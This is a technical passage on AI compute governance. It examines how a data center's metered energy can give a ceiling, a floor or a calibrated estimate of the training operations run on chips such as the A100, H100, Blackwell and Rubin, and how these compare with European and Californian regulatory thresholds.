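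Suppose a verifier subtracts the chips' idle energy, then divides the rest by the measured average energy per operation instead of the marginal energy. The resulting ceiling would be 35 percent too low in INT8 and 31 percent too low in FP16. Dividing by the data-sheet figure would make the FP16 ceiling 41 percent too low. If 1 million joules remain after the subtraction, the correct INT8 ceiling is 2.0 × 10^18 operations, but the average would give 1.3 × 10^18.

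Faster software would lower the measured average energy per operation, so a verifier cannot fully rely on that average, even when subtracting nothing from the meter reading. In the INT8 tests, the A100 reached only about half its published rate. At the full rate, the idle draw would add about 0.13 pJ per operation instead of 0.26, and the average would fall from 0.79 to about 0.66 pJ. The marginal energy per operation excludes the idle draw, so dividing the whole meter reading by it gives a looser upper bound on operations that holds however fast the chips run.

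A lower voltage would also reduce the marginal energy per operation. If the A100 ran at the top of its assumed voltage range during the tests, running it at the bottom would lower the INT8 minimum from 0.51 pJ to 0.34 pJ and raise the ceiling by 50%.

### What real model layers cost

Multiplying zeros takes the least energy but is useless to someone training a model in secret. Kimpson and colleagues therefore repeated the 10-second experiment with a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They fed the layer data from real text and converted it to INT8, except for its attention step, which relates the tokens of a text to one another and stayed in FP16. They ran the layer in two configurations with different shares of attention.

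Each additional operation used 2.54 pJ in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in the other. Dividing by 2.5 pJ instead of 0.51 pJ lowers the ceiling by a factor of five, from 2.0 × 10^18 to 4.0 × 10^17 operations for the same 1 million joules.

This tighter ceiling holds only if all the operations on site used at least as much energy as those in the tested layer, and a power meter cannot show that they did. Kimpson and colleagues present the figure as a case study and do not claim that every useful computation uses this much energy.

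There is reason to think some useful work takes less energy. Even with the data that required the most energy, plain FP16 multiplication on the A100 averaged 2.19 pJ per operation, including idle power. A layer that ran mostly in INT8 should have used less than this if arithmetic used most of the energy. Much of the 2.5 pJ probably went to moving data and rescaling numbers between formats, and better software can reduce both. The 5 percent saving that Liu and colleagues found on the B200 came from software alone, on a calculation that specialists had already optimized.

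### Blackwell, Rubin and four-bit arithmetic

The A100 is six years old, and newer chips use much less energy per operation. Blackwell chips added FP4, a floating-point format with four bits per number. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA publishes an FP4 rate for training as well as for answering queries, so a verifier cannot assume that training uses longer formats. The European and Californian thresholds count operations regardless of format, so an FP4 operation counts as much as an FP32 one.

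Calculating the ceiling requires dense peak rates, which on the H100 are half the sparse ones. Newer chips have a different ratio in FP4. Wccftech lists 15 quadrillion (15 × 10^15) dense and 20 quadrillion sparse operations per second for Blackwell Ultra, and NVIDIA confirms the dense figure. NVIDIA gives 35 quadrillion dense and 50 quadrillion sparse for Rubin. Halving Rubin's sparse rate would understate its dense rate by almost 30 percent and make the ceiling too low.

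Rubin's power rating is less certain. It has reportedly risen from 1,800 to 2,300 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. The table uses the higher figure. It applies the shortcut to each chip and gives the resulting ceiling for the 30-megawatt site over 90 days.

| Chip and power rating | Format | Dense peak (10^15 per second) | Energy per operation | Ceiling for the site |
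|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 700 W | BF16 | 0.99 | 0.71 pJ | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| H100, 700 W | FP8 | 1.98 | 0.35 pJ | 6.6 × 10^26 |
| Blackwell, 1,200 W | FP8 | 5 | 0.24 pJ | 9.7 × 10^26 |
| Blackwell, 1,200 W | FP4 | 10 | 0.12 pJ | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 1,400 W | FP4 | 15 | 0.093 pJ | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Rubin, 2,300 W | BF16 | 4 | 0.58 pJ | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 2,300 W | FP8 | 17.5 | 0.13 pJ | 1.8 × 10^27 |
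| Rubin, 2,300 W | FP4 | 35 | 0.066 pJ | 3.6 × 10^27 |

The meter reading rules out a run of 10^27 operations if the site has H100s, but not if it has Rubin chips, whether they run in FP8 or FP4. The minimum energy for 10^25 operations, the European threshold, falls from about 1 GWh on H100s in FP8 to 0.18 GWh on Rubin in FP4. If the lower power rating of 1,800 watts applied, Rubin's energy per FP4 operation would drop to 0.051 pJ and the site's ceiling would rise to 4.5 × 10^27 operations.

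Real chips come close to the Blackwell figures. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports measured rates on a B200 of 7.7 quadrillion operations per second in FP4 and 3.85 quadrillion in FP8. Liu and colleagues found that a B200 can draw about 1,100 watts for the first few hundred milliseconds under load before settling at 1,000. If the benchmarked chip stayed within 1,100 watts, it used at most 0.14 pJ per operation in FP4 and 0.29 pJ in FP8. The FP8 figure is below the 0.35 pJ that Liu and colleagues measured in steady operation, so their result cannot serve as a minimum.

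NVIDIA's plan for a large Rubin site suggests that the Rubin figures should also include a margin. The plan puts 40,000 of the chips in a 100-megawatt data center, or 2,500 watts of site power per chip. If each chip drew 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per chip would remain for processors, networking and cooling. The chips in such a site therefore probably run below their maximum power rating, and so at a lower voltage and with less energy per operation.

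### How fast the minimum is falling

Pilz and colleagues found that efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, based on dense peak rates through early 2025. Since then, 16-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's chips has improved more slowly. From the A100 in 2020 to Rubin in 2026, the data-sheet energy of a BF16 operation fell from 1.28 to 0.58 pJ, a factor of about 1.14 a year.

The energy used by the most energy-efficient operation available fell much faster, from 0.64 pJ on the A100 (in INT8) to 0.066 pJ on Rubin (in FP4), or by a factor of about 1.46 a year. Most of that gain came from shorter number formats. A verifier who could prove that a Rubin site used only BF16 would lower the upper bound almost ninefold, from 3.6 × 10^27 to 4.1 × 10^26 operations. At an H100 site, the same proof would only halve the bound.

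Google's chips, called TPUs, are harder to place on this scale. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the new TPU 8t performs 12.6 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, and a group of 1,152 TPU 8i chips reaches 11.6 × 10^18 in FP8, or about 10 quadrillion per chip. Calculating energy per operation from these rates would require a power rating. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports Google's claim that the new chips deliver twice the performance per watt of Ironwood, the previous generation. A verifier would need a reliable energy figure for Ironwood to convert that ratio into joules.

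### When nobody knows the chip

An operator might also use a custom chip with secret specifications, so the verifier would have no data sheet. Physics still sets a minimum energy use for any conventional chip, including those made with CMOS, the standard technology for silicon processors. Under Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

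If each operation erased one bit at the Landauer minimum energy, the 30-megawatt site could execute 8 × 10^34 operations in 90 days. CMOS chips cannot come close to this efficiency, because they charge and discharge whole wires to change a bit, and their transistors leak current. An FP4 operation on Rubin uses about 20 million times the Landauer minimum. A ceiling of 8 × 10^34 operations would not help a regulator, because it is hundreds of millions of times California's threshold.

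It is more practical to take the best known chip and add a safety margin. Google's claim shows that efficiency can double in a single generation. If the unknown chip were twice as efficient as Rubin in FP4, it would use 0.033 pJ per operation, and the site's ceiling would be 7.1 × 10^27 operations, more than 20 times the BF16 figure for H100s. But the factor of two is a guess, so this ceiling is not proven. To get a firm ceiling, inspectors would have to identify the chip or test a sample of it.

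## Why does the same energy total give almost no floor?

A ceiling on operations depends on the least energy that an operation can use. A floor depends on the most energy it can use, and on how much of the metered energy could have gone to things other than arithmetic. In the energy equation, the number of operations is smallest when overhead and energy per operation are both as high as possible:

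**N ≥ (E − highest possible overhead energy) / highest possible energy per operation**

Every chip has a minimum energy per operation but no maximum. An operator can increase the energy per operation by choosing a longer number format, raising the voltage, or making the chip fetch each number from main memory every time it is used. The chip could even copy data back and forth for an hour between multiplications. As the highest possible energy per operation grows, the floor on the number of operations shrinks towards zero.

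Overhead alone can bring the floor to zero. A building full of electric heaters could use 64.8 GWh in 90 days without executing any operations. A verifier who knows only the meter reading has to allow for this, so the highest possible overhead equals E, which leaves no energy that must have gone to computation.

Suppose inspectors could show that overhead took at most half of the energy at the 30-megawatt site, and that no operation used more than 19.5 pJ, the highest average in the A100 tests. The floor would then be 6.0 × 10^24 operations, which is about 1/55 of the BF16 ceiling for H100s and below both legal thresholds. Even this floor would be unreliable, because 19.5 pJ is only the highest value from one set of tests on a different chip.

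A floor matters when an operator might overstate its work. An operator could declare a training run that never took place, use the chips for something else, and attribute the electricity to the declared run. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared computation ran, and note that a power meter cannot confirm this.

### From 64.8 GWh to an estimate

With enough assumptions, a verifier can still estimate how much training an energy total represents. The table gives such an estimate for the 30-megawatt site over 90 days, with H100s running in BF16.

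| Stage | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Site meter | 30 MW for 90 days | 64.8 GWh |
| Computing equipment | PUE of 1.2 | 54.0 GWh |
| Accelerators | 60% of equipment power | 32.4 GWh, or 15 MW |
| Number of chips | 700 W each | 21,400 |
| Operations at peak rate | 989 trillion per second per chip | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Model FLOP | 38% utilization | 6.3 × 10^25 |

The estimate is about a fifth of the 3.3 × 10^26 ceiling because half of the energy never reaches the accelerators, and the accelerators complete only 38 percent of the operations they could at their peak rate.

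The utilization figure is the hardest to justify. It lies within the range of 20 to 60 percent that Erben and colleagues give for language models. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers commonly achieve about 50 percent in training. The next table varies only the utilization, and every row fits the same meter reading if each chip still draws 700 watts.

| Utilization | Model FLOP in 90 days |
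|---|---|
| 60% | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| 38% | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 20% | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 0% | 0 |

The site passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at any utilization above about 6 percent, but passes the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP only above 61 percent. If a verifier already knew that the site had spent the whole period on one well-run training job, the estimate would be good evidence that the job exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but the verifier cannot learn that from the meter.

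The figure of 700 watts per chip is also uncertain. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) reports that H100s averaged 38 percent of their rated power, or 266 watts, on smaller training jobs and peaked at 140 percent on larger ones. At 266 watts per chip, 15 megawatts would supply 56,400 chips instead of 21,400. At 10 percent utilization, those chips would complete 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the figure in the table. The verifier would need to count the chips to choose between the two cases.

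### Cooling, power conversion and networking

The assumption that half the energy reaches the accelerators is realistic for a commercial site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. The site holds about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips, but Meta's planners calculated that it could have held 108,000 H100s at 700 watts each. Those H100s would have drawn 75.6 megawatts, or 50 percent of the site's power. An average building would have held 21,600 of them, almost the same number as in the example.

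The GB200s account for a slightly larger share. Meta first planned to limit each one to 960 watts, at which 83,000 chips draw 79.7 megawatts, or 53 percent of the total. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 50 to 70 percent for accelerators' share of data-center power.

Meta's plan also shows where the rest goes. Each of the site's main switchboards supplies about 3 megawatts, and the planners reserved a tenth of that for cooling and other mechanical systems. Hot weather sometimes briefly pushed cooling above its planned share. Within a rack of 36 chips, the accelerators and their memory take 34.6 of 56.0 kilowatts, or 62 percent. The switches that connect the chips take another 9.4 kilowatts, and general-purpose processors with their memory take 3.6. Fans, network cards, storage and power conversion use most of the remainder. The network linking the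 racks takes a further 8 to 9 percent of the site's power.

Conversion losses depend on the equipment. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that 90 percent of the power entering an H100's supply chain reaches the chip. A chip drawing 700 watts would then take about 778 watts from the grid.

These shares come from companies that want as much of their power as possible to reach the chips. They are useful for an estimate, but calculating a floor requires assuming the highest overhead an operator could arrange. An operator trying to inflate the meter reading could run the chillers harder than necessary or install inefficient power supplies.

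Metering the accelerators separately would remove most of this uncertainty, but only if the readings are not too high. Ardestani and colleagues found that the sensors built into Meta's rack power supplies consistently overstated consumption, and they corrected the readings against sensors further up the power supply. Overstated readings would push a floor above the true number of operations, though a ceiling would still be valid, only looser.

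Unlike the ceiling, the floor can tolerate unmetered electricity, but it fails if the verifier attributes energy to the chips that actually went elsewhere.

### Idle and underused chips

Some of the electricity that reaches an accelerator keeps the chip switched on even when it has no work. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew 16 to 24 percent of its 400-watt rating when idle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives the H100's idle draw as about 100 watts, or 14 percent of its rating. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) reports an idle draw of about 135 watts for the B300, a newer NVIDIA chip.

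If all 21,400 H100s at the site sat idle for 90 days, they would use 4.6 GWh. Dividing that energy by the H100's 0.71 pJ per BF16 operation gives a ceiling of 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the European threshold, even though the chips would have performed no operations.

The idle draw continues during a job. Chung and colleagues give the example of a chip that uses only 60 percent of its computing units during a task. The unused units still draw power until the task ends, so a poorly organized job uses more energy for the same work. They measured H100s and B200s running models that were answering queries, not training. Processing more queries together reduced the energy per token by a factor of three to five, mainly because it kept the chips busier.

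Spreading a training job over more chips has a smaller effect. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) compares runs that trained FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model, with the same number of examples per step. Four H100s used 115.6 kWh and took 105 hours. Sixteen H100s finished in 32 hours but used 145.3 kWh, or 26 percent more, because each chip had less work to do between exchanges with the others. A verifier who used the four-chip run to convert energy into computation would overestimate the sixteen-chip run's computation by about a quarter.

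### Time spent communicating

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results. Usually, each group of chips processes its own part of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine these changes, and every chip waits for the combined result before starting the next step. Combining the changes requires some additions, but far fewer operations than calculating them.

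Reports differ on how far power falls during the exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a chip can draw close to its rated power while calculating and close to its idle power while communicating. *EasyRider* (2026) gives a drop of 80 percent for the H100, and estimates that the power drawn by a job on 50,000 chips might fall from 35 megawatts to 7 within milliseconds. The drop was smaller in the B300 report, where the chips drew about 640 watts while communicating, nearly five times their idle power.

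*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a much smaller figure of 30 percent. This is a simulation setting taken from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), so it is weaker evidence than a measurement. Ko and Zhu also cite profiling studies in which the calculation phase filled 55 to 80 percent of each step, leaving 20 to 45 percent for communication and other low-power work.

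Together, these figures give a range for the share of the accelerators' energy that goes to the low-power phase:

| Fall in power | Low-power phase is 20% of the time | Low-power phase is 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% of energy | 36% of energy |
| 80% | 5% of energy | 14% of energy |

A shallow drop in power weakens the floor more than a deep one, because the chips use more energy while doing little arithmetic. A deep drop is also easy to see in a detailed power record, so a verifier could at least measure how long it lasted.

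Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in software. Developers try to have chips send one set of results while they calculate the next. This overlap keeps average power high and shortens the job, but *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* found that it also raised peak power and slowed the calculations, because both tasks compete for the same parts of the chip.

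### Waiting for memory

Even a chip that is not waiting for other chips may be waiting for its own memory, and it keeps drawing power while it waits. Such waits happen when a calculation performs few operations on each number it fetches.

Ardestani and colleagues ran FP8 matrix multiplications on the GB200 under several power limits. Those with fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte of data barely slowed down when the limit fell. These multiplications were unlikely to reach the chip's peak rate even at full power, so extra power produced little extra arithmetic.

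Memory waits can cancel the savings from a shorter number format. Chung and colleagues compared the energy language models used to answer queries in FP8 and BF16. With 8 to 16 queries at a time, FP8 used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30 percent and a maximum of 56 percent. Converting numbers to FP8 adds steps that involve little arithmetic, and small batches leave the FP8 circuits underused. With 65 to 256 queries at a time, FP8 used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons. A verifier who knows the number format therefore cannot assume that the chips used it efficiently.

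### Failures and slow hardware

Because every chip waits for the slowest one, a single fault can waste energy across a whole cluster. Kimpson and colleagues' study of training detection cites evidence that overheating chips, congested network links and overloaded processors can reduce throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Measurements in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) show some of this waiting. While eight servers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, power regularly fell on all of them at once. It also fell on individual servers during the calculation phase, probably while they waited for results from others.

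A crash wastes energy in a different way, by forcing the run to repeat work. If a run saves its state every three hours and crashes once a day, it loses an average of an hour and a half of work per crash, or about 6 percent of its time, not counting the time to restart.

In a deadlock, chips wait for one another indefinitely and the job stops. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* describes deadlocks in which NVIDIA's standard activity counter stayed at 100 percent while the cluster completed no work. That counter, also called "utilization", shows only that a program is occupying the chip. The report recommends watching power instead, because power falls when chips wait. This helps engineers find faults in their own cluster, but a verifier cannot rely on it because an operator can keep the power up with other work.

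### Operations that do not count towards training

The losses so far mostly reduce the number of operations per joule. A chip can also run at full speed on operations that don't count toward the reported training total, so even a firm floor on hardware operations would not be a floor on model FLOP.

Recomputation is the most common reason for a gap between model FLOP and hardware operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which a data center reports a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. If the 30-megawatt site had the same ratio, its estimated 6.3 × 10^25 model FLOP would correspond to 9.4 × 10^25 hardware operations.

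Developers can repeat much less than this. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) introduced a selective method that repeats only the part of the attention step that needs a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. The extra work depends on how many tokens the model reads at once and on its width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For 8,192 tokens and a width of 16,384, the paper's approximate formula gives about 8 percent more operations, while adding up its counts for each step gives less than 3 percent. The meter cannot show which method a developer used, and nothing prevents an operator from repeating the same calculation many times.

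Some data centers also run meaningless calculations to keep their power draw steady. When tens of thousands of chips alternate between calculating and communicating, a site's demand can swing by tens of megawatts, once a second or more often. Choukse and colleagues warn that swings at certain frequencies could damage power-station turbines or destabilize the grid. Utilities may therefore limit how quickly and how far a site's demand can change.

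Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks each chip's activity and, whenever the real work pauses, runs matrix multiplications whose results serve no purpose. Firefly could raise a chip's draw to its rated power while slowing the real job by less than 5 percent.

The GB200 has a similar function in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power of up to 90 percent of the chip's rating, and the chip keeps drawing that much when its work pauses. Another setting controls how long it does this after the work ends. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90 percent minimum on a power record from a real H100 training job, the job's energy use rose by 10.5 percent. If the example site smoothed its load this way with the same total energy use, its estimated training computation would fall from 6.3 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

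Meta has used its own version on a training cluster. According to Ardestani and colleagues, a small program runs continuously alongside the training job and yields the chip when the job needs it. The program sends a stream of instructions to the matrix circuits, using only data already inside them, and can raise a GB200's power draw to nearly 800 watts. Running it on all 83,000 chips would draw about 66 megawatts with no training taking place.

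Batteries can steady the load with much less waste by charging during pauses and discharging during calculation. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack-level batteries with smoothing on the chips. A verifier therefore cannot treat power-smoothing software as a sign of deception, although the same software could make an idle site look busy.

### Why power above idle does not prove arithmetic

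If a verifier knows how many chips there are and the most power they can draw when idle, a higher reading from the accelerators proves that the chips were active. At the example site, 21,400 idle H100s would draw about 2.1 megawatts, so a reading of 15 megawatts would show that the chips were active, but not what they were doing.

In the B300 measurements, communication raised each chip's power by about 500 watts above idle, with very little arithmetic. Copying data within a chip's memory also uses energy without any multiplications. With a hardware power minimum like the GB200's, the operator can choose the wattage directly. So even when power is above idle, the minimum number of operations consistent with it is close to zero.

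### Which extra facts would raise the floor

A useful floor requires a maximum for overhead and a maximum for energy per operation. Inspectors could establish the maximum overhead by metering the accelerators separately and measuring their highest idle power. Establishing the maximum energy per operation requires evidence about the programs the chips ran. For example, the operator could give the verifier its training code, and the verifier could run part of it on similar chips and measure the energy.

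Suppose the accelerators at the example site used 32.4 GWh, or 1.17 × 10^14 joules. If they drew no more than 100 watts each when idle, the idle draw accounts for at most 0.17 × 10^14 joules and leaves 1.0 × 10^14. Suppose also that the verifier's tests show that the declared code never uses more than 2 pJ above idle per hardware operation, including memory and communication. The floor would then be

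(1.17 × 10^14 − 0.17 × 10^14) J / 2 pJ = 5.0 × 10^25 hardware operations.

To convert this to model FLOP, the verifier needs an upper limit on its ratio to model FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could cap this ratio, although banning recomputation completely would make training considerably less efficient. With a cap of 1.5, the floor would be 3.3 × 10^25 model FLOP, well above the European threshold.

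This result depends on the chips running only the declared code. If they used half of the energy above idle for smoothing loads or other programs, the floor on declared work would fall by half. The verifier would need to prohibit such loads or measure them separately. The verifier would also need to allow a margin for differences between the tested chips and those on site, and for any uncertainty about clock speed and voltage.

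A verifier who doesn't know the program may still be able to narrow the possibilities to a short list. Baker and colleagues describe a "menu of options", in which the same measurements could fit one number of operations for a certain kind of training and another for answering queries. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of these workloads.

Evidence of the computation can establish a floor more directly. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals and check that the results match the saved copies. The verifier can then calculate the number of operations from the code and the size of the model. The check has to guard against an operator who could exaggerate the total by forging records or padding the code with useless calculations.

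Cryptocurrency mining is a simpler precedent. Miners search for a number that solves a mathematical puzzle. A valid answer is easy to check, and finding one takes a predictable number of attempts on average. Kimpson and colleagues note that similar schemes for useful calculations can provide lower bounds on declared work. These bounds come from the answers and do not depend on the meter reading.

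## Can calibration turn an energy total into a good estimate?

A verifier who has neither the operator's code nor its results can still convert energy into operations at a typical rate. To find that rate, the verifier runs programs with known operation counts on similar chips, measures the energy they use, and fits a formula to the measurements. This procedure, called calibration, produces an estimate that can be much closer to the true count than an upper or lower bound, but only if the operator's workload resembles the calibration workloads. A bound holds whatever the operator ran, if the verifier's information about the meter and the hardware is correct.

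Epoch AI makes estimates of this kind from chip time instead of energy. For ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020, it used the developer's statement that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older NVIDIA data-center chip with a peak rate of 125 trillion operations per second in FP16, so the capacity ceiling for the run was 2.7 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilization, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21. It considers 30 to 50 percent typical for large distributed runs, and 50 percent would have given 1.35 × 10^22. If utilization was actually 10 percent, the ceiling still holds but the estimate is three times too high.

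### A formula fitted on small machines

Power readings might replace the assumed utilization. A researcher on a University of Chicago fellowship tried this in two experiments in 2026. The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small NVIDIA GPU and a maximum power of 25 watts. The second used two V100 GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between chips. On both machines, a script trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on random tokens. A software library calculated the true operation count from the matrix sizes.

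For the V100s, the estimator was

**model FLOP ≈ (net energy − memory energy − link energy − fixed power × time) / energy per operation**

| Term | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Net energy | Energy the chips used beyond their idle draw | Power sensors on the chips, read twice a second |
| Memory energy | Terabytes moved between each chip and its memory × energy per terabyte | Memory activity counter × fitted constant |
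| Link energy | Terabytes exchanged between the two chips × energy per terabyte | Traffic counter × fitted constant |
| Fixed power | Extra power that any job draws, whatever its size | Fitted constant |
| Time | Length of the job | Clock |
| Energy per operation | Remaining energy divided by the known operation count | Fitted constant |

The Jetson version had no link term, because the board has only one GPU.

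This is the earlier energy equation solved for the number of operations. It uses the overhead and energy per operation that best fit the calibration workloads, whereas the upper and lower bounds use extreme values.

On the Jetson, the researcher had 21 usable workloads. For each test, the researcher picked 14 of them at random for calibration and applied the fitted formula to the other seven. Over 200 such splits, the mean error was 4.5 percent, and overestimates and underestimates almost canceled. However, 59 percent of the splits contained at least one test workload with an error above 10 percent. If the errors were independent, the estimate would be off by more than 10 percent for roughly one workload in eight.

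The V100 experiment used 88 workloads, ran each of them ten times, and set aside a third for testing in each split. Its accuracy depended on the inputs and the type of formula:

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

Half of the workloads had errors larger than these medians. Deliberately unusual workloads raised the errors further, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low.

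Surprisingly, the formula became more accurate without the memory and link data. If power alone is enough, a verifier needs only power meters, not access to the network connections. But there are less encouraging explanations for the improvement. The V100's memory counter records how often the memory interface is active, not how much data passes through it, so the memory term was inaccurate from the start. The workloads were also similar to one another, and memory traffic would probably matter more in a set that included jobs limited by memory speed.

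### The 80 percent filter

Both experiments excluded workloads that kept the chips busy less than 80 percent of the time on average, on the reasoning that a developer with expensive hardware would want to use it fully. The filter removed 5 of 26 workloads on the Jetson and 3 of 91 on the V100s. The V100 figure understates the filter's importance, because the researcher had already enlarged those workloads so that big matrix multiplications would fill both chips.

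A meter reading gives almost no lower bound on computation, largely because chips can sit idle or wait for long periods. When they don't, energy and operations rise together, and a fitted formula works well. The accuracy of both estimators therefore depends on whether the operator kept its chips busy with ordinary training, which a power meter cannot show.

At the 30-megawatt example site, the accelerators used 32.4 GWh and completed an estimated 6.3 × 10^25 model FLOP, or one per 1.85 pJ. Suppose a verifier had measured that rate on well-run training jobs. If the operator then used half the energy for load-smoothing calculations, the formula would still give 6.3 × 10^25, twice the true figure.

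When a verifier adds up many jobs, some errors shrink because overestimates cancel underestimates, but the error from constant waste remains. If a cluster loses a third of its energy to slow network links every day, the estimate is off in the same direction every day.

The verifier could ask for the activity readings behind the filter, but they come from software that the operator controls. They are also a poor measure of how much arithmetic a chip does. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports that an AMD chip showed 100 percent activity in every training run, including runs in which it achieved about 1 percent of its peak rate.

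The tests also used only one number format per device, FP32 for every Jetson workload and FP16 for every V100 workload. On the A100, changing the format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, far more than any error in these experiments, so a verifier would have to know the format before choosing a conversion rate.

### Measurements on an H100 server

The Jetson and the V100s are small or old, and those experiments used sensors inside the machines. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) tested more relevant hardware, a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*. They measured the server's power at the rack's distribution unit, so the readings include its processors, memory and fans.

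They trained ResNet, an image classifier, with two batch sizes (the number of images the chips process in each step). They also fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images, built on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. Two stress tests pushed the hardware as hard as possible.

| Workload | Median power | Duration | Energy | Average GPU activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – | – |
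| ResNet, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh | 36% |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh | 77% |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 kW | 8 hours | 62 kWh | 93% |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 7.97 kW | 1 hour | 8 kWh | 100% |
| Stress test, GPUs and processors | 8.43 kW | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh | 100% |

The server's rated maximum is 10.2 kilowatts, and no workload came close to it. An estimate based on the rating would have overstated the Llama run's energy use by just over 30 percent.

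The Llama run and the GPU stress test drew nearly the same power, 7.92 and 7.97 kilowatts. The stress test multiplies matrices continuously without training a model. A verifier who saw only the median power could not tell which of the two had run.

The ResNet runs are a more serious problem for calibration. Both trained the same network on the same images for 200 passes, so they required essentially the same model FLOP, but the run with small batches used four times as much energy. Even after subtracting the server's idle draw, as the Jetson and V100 estimators do, the small-batch run used about 73 kWh and the other used 20 kWh. A verifier who calibrated on the efficient run would therefore overestimate the small-batch run's FLOP by a factor of 3.6.

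An 80 percent activity filter would have excluded both ResNet runs and kept only the Llama run.

### From known work to power

Engineers more often need to predict power from a workload, for example to plan a building's electricity supply. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, built such a model from the Brookhaven data and published benchmark runs on up to 64 servers. It predicts the average power of a server with eight H100s:

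*power = 1.86 kW + B × log(x) / (5.11 + log(x))*

Here x is the number of operations per server in one training step, and the logarithm is to base 10. B is 6.89 kilowatts for language models and 6.28 for image classifiers. The first term is the server's idle power. Multiplying the predicted power by the known duration of the run gives the run's energy.

The energy predictions had an average error of 11.5 percent. Multiplying the duration by the chips' rated power gave an error of 27 percent, because this leaves out the rest of the server. Using the server's rated power instead gave an error of 37 percent. On four runs outside the fitted data, the model's error was 5.4 percent.

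The researchers excluded the small-batch ResNet run from the final fit because its chips spent much of the time waiting for memory, which they considered untypical of commercial training. Excluding it is reasonable for planning a power supply, but for a verifier it has the same drawback as the 80 percent filter.

The formula is also of little use for estimating operations from measured power, because the predicted power barely changes with the number of operations per step. For a language model, going from 10^16 to 10^17 operations per step raises the predicted power from 7.08 to 7.16 kilowatts, or about 1 percent. A reading 2 percent above 7.08 kilowatts would therefore imply about 90 times as many operations per step. One reason is that larger steps take longer, so a server can do far more work per step at almost the same power.

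A much simpler prediction does about as well on the same data, because a busy server's power varies so little. In the seven runs behind the final fit, average power per server ranged from 5.76 to 7.79 kilowatts. A fixed guess of 6.8 kilowatts, chosen with hindsight and without any operation count, has an average error of about 9 percent on those runs. Much of the model's advantage over rated power therefore comes from starting with realistic wattages.

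### Why the reverse calculation is harder

A known workload determines how much of each activity the chips perform, and the energies can simply be added up. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, calculated the energy of A100 workloads as

*energy = sum of (amount of each activity × its energy cost) + static power × time*

The activities include arithmetic in the chip's matrix circuits, arithmetic in its general-purpose circuits, and data movement at each level of memory. The researchers took the energy figure for each activity from published measurements of individual components and did not fit these figures to language-model workloads. For training, their average error was 4.4 percent on single chips and 3.0 percent on groups of up to eight.

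A verifier with one energy total would have to run this sum backwards. With the energy costs that Karfakis and colleagues use, one joule on an A100 would pay for any of the following:

- 1.4 × 10^12 FP16 operations in the matrix circuits
- 7.7 × 10^10 FP16 operations in the general-purpose circuits
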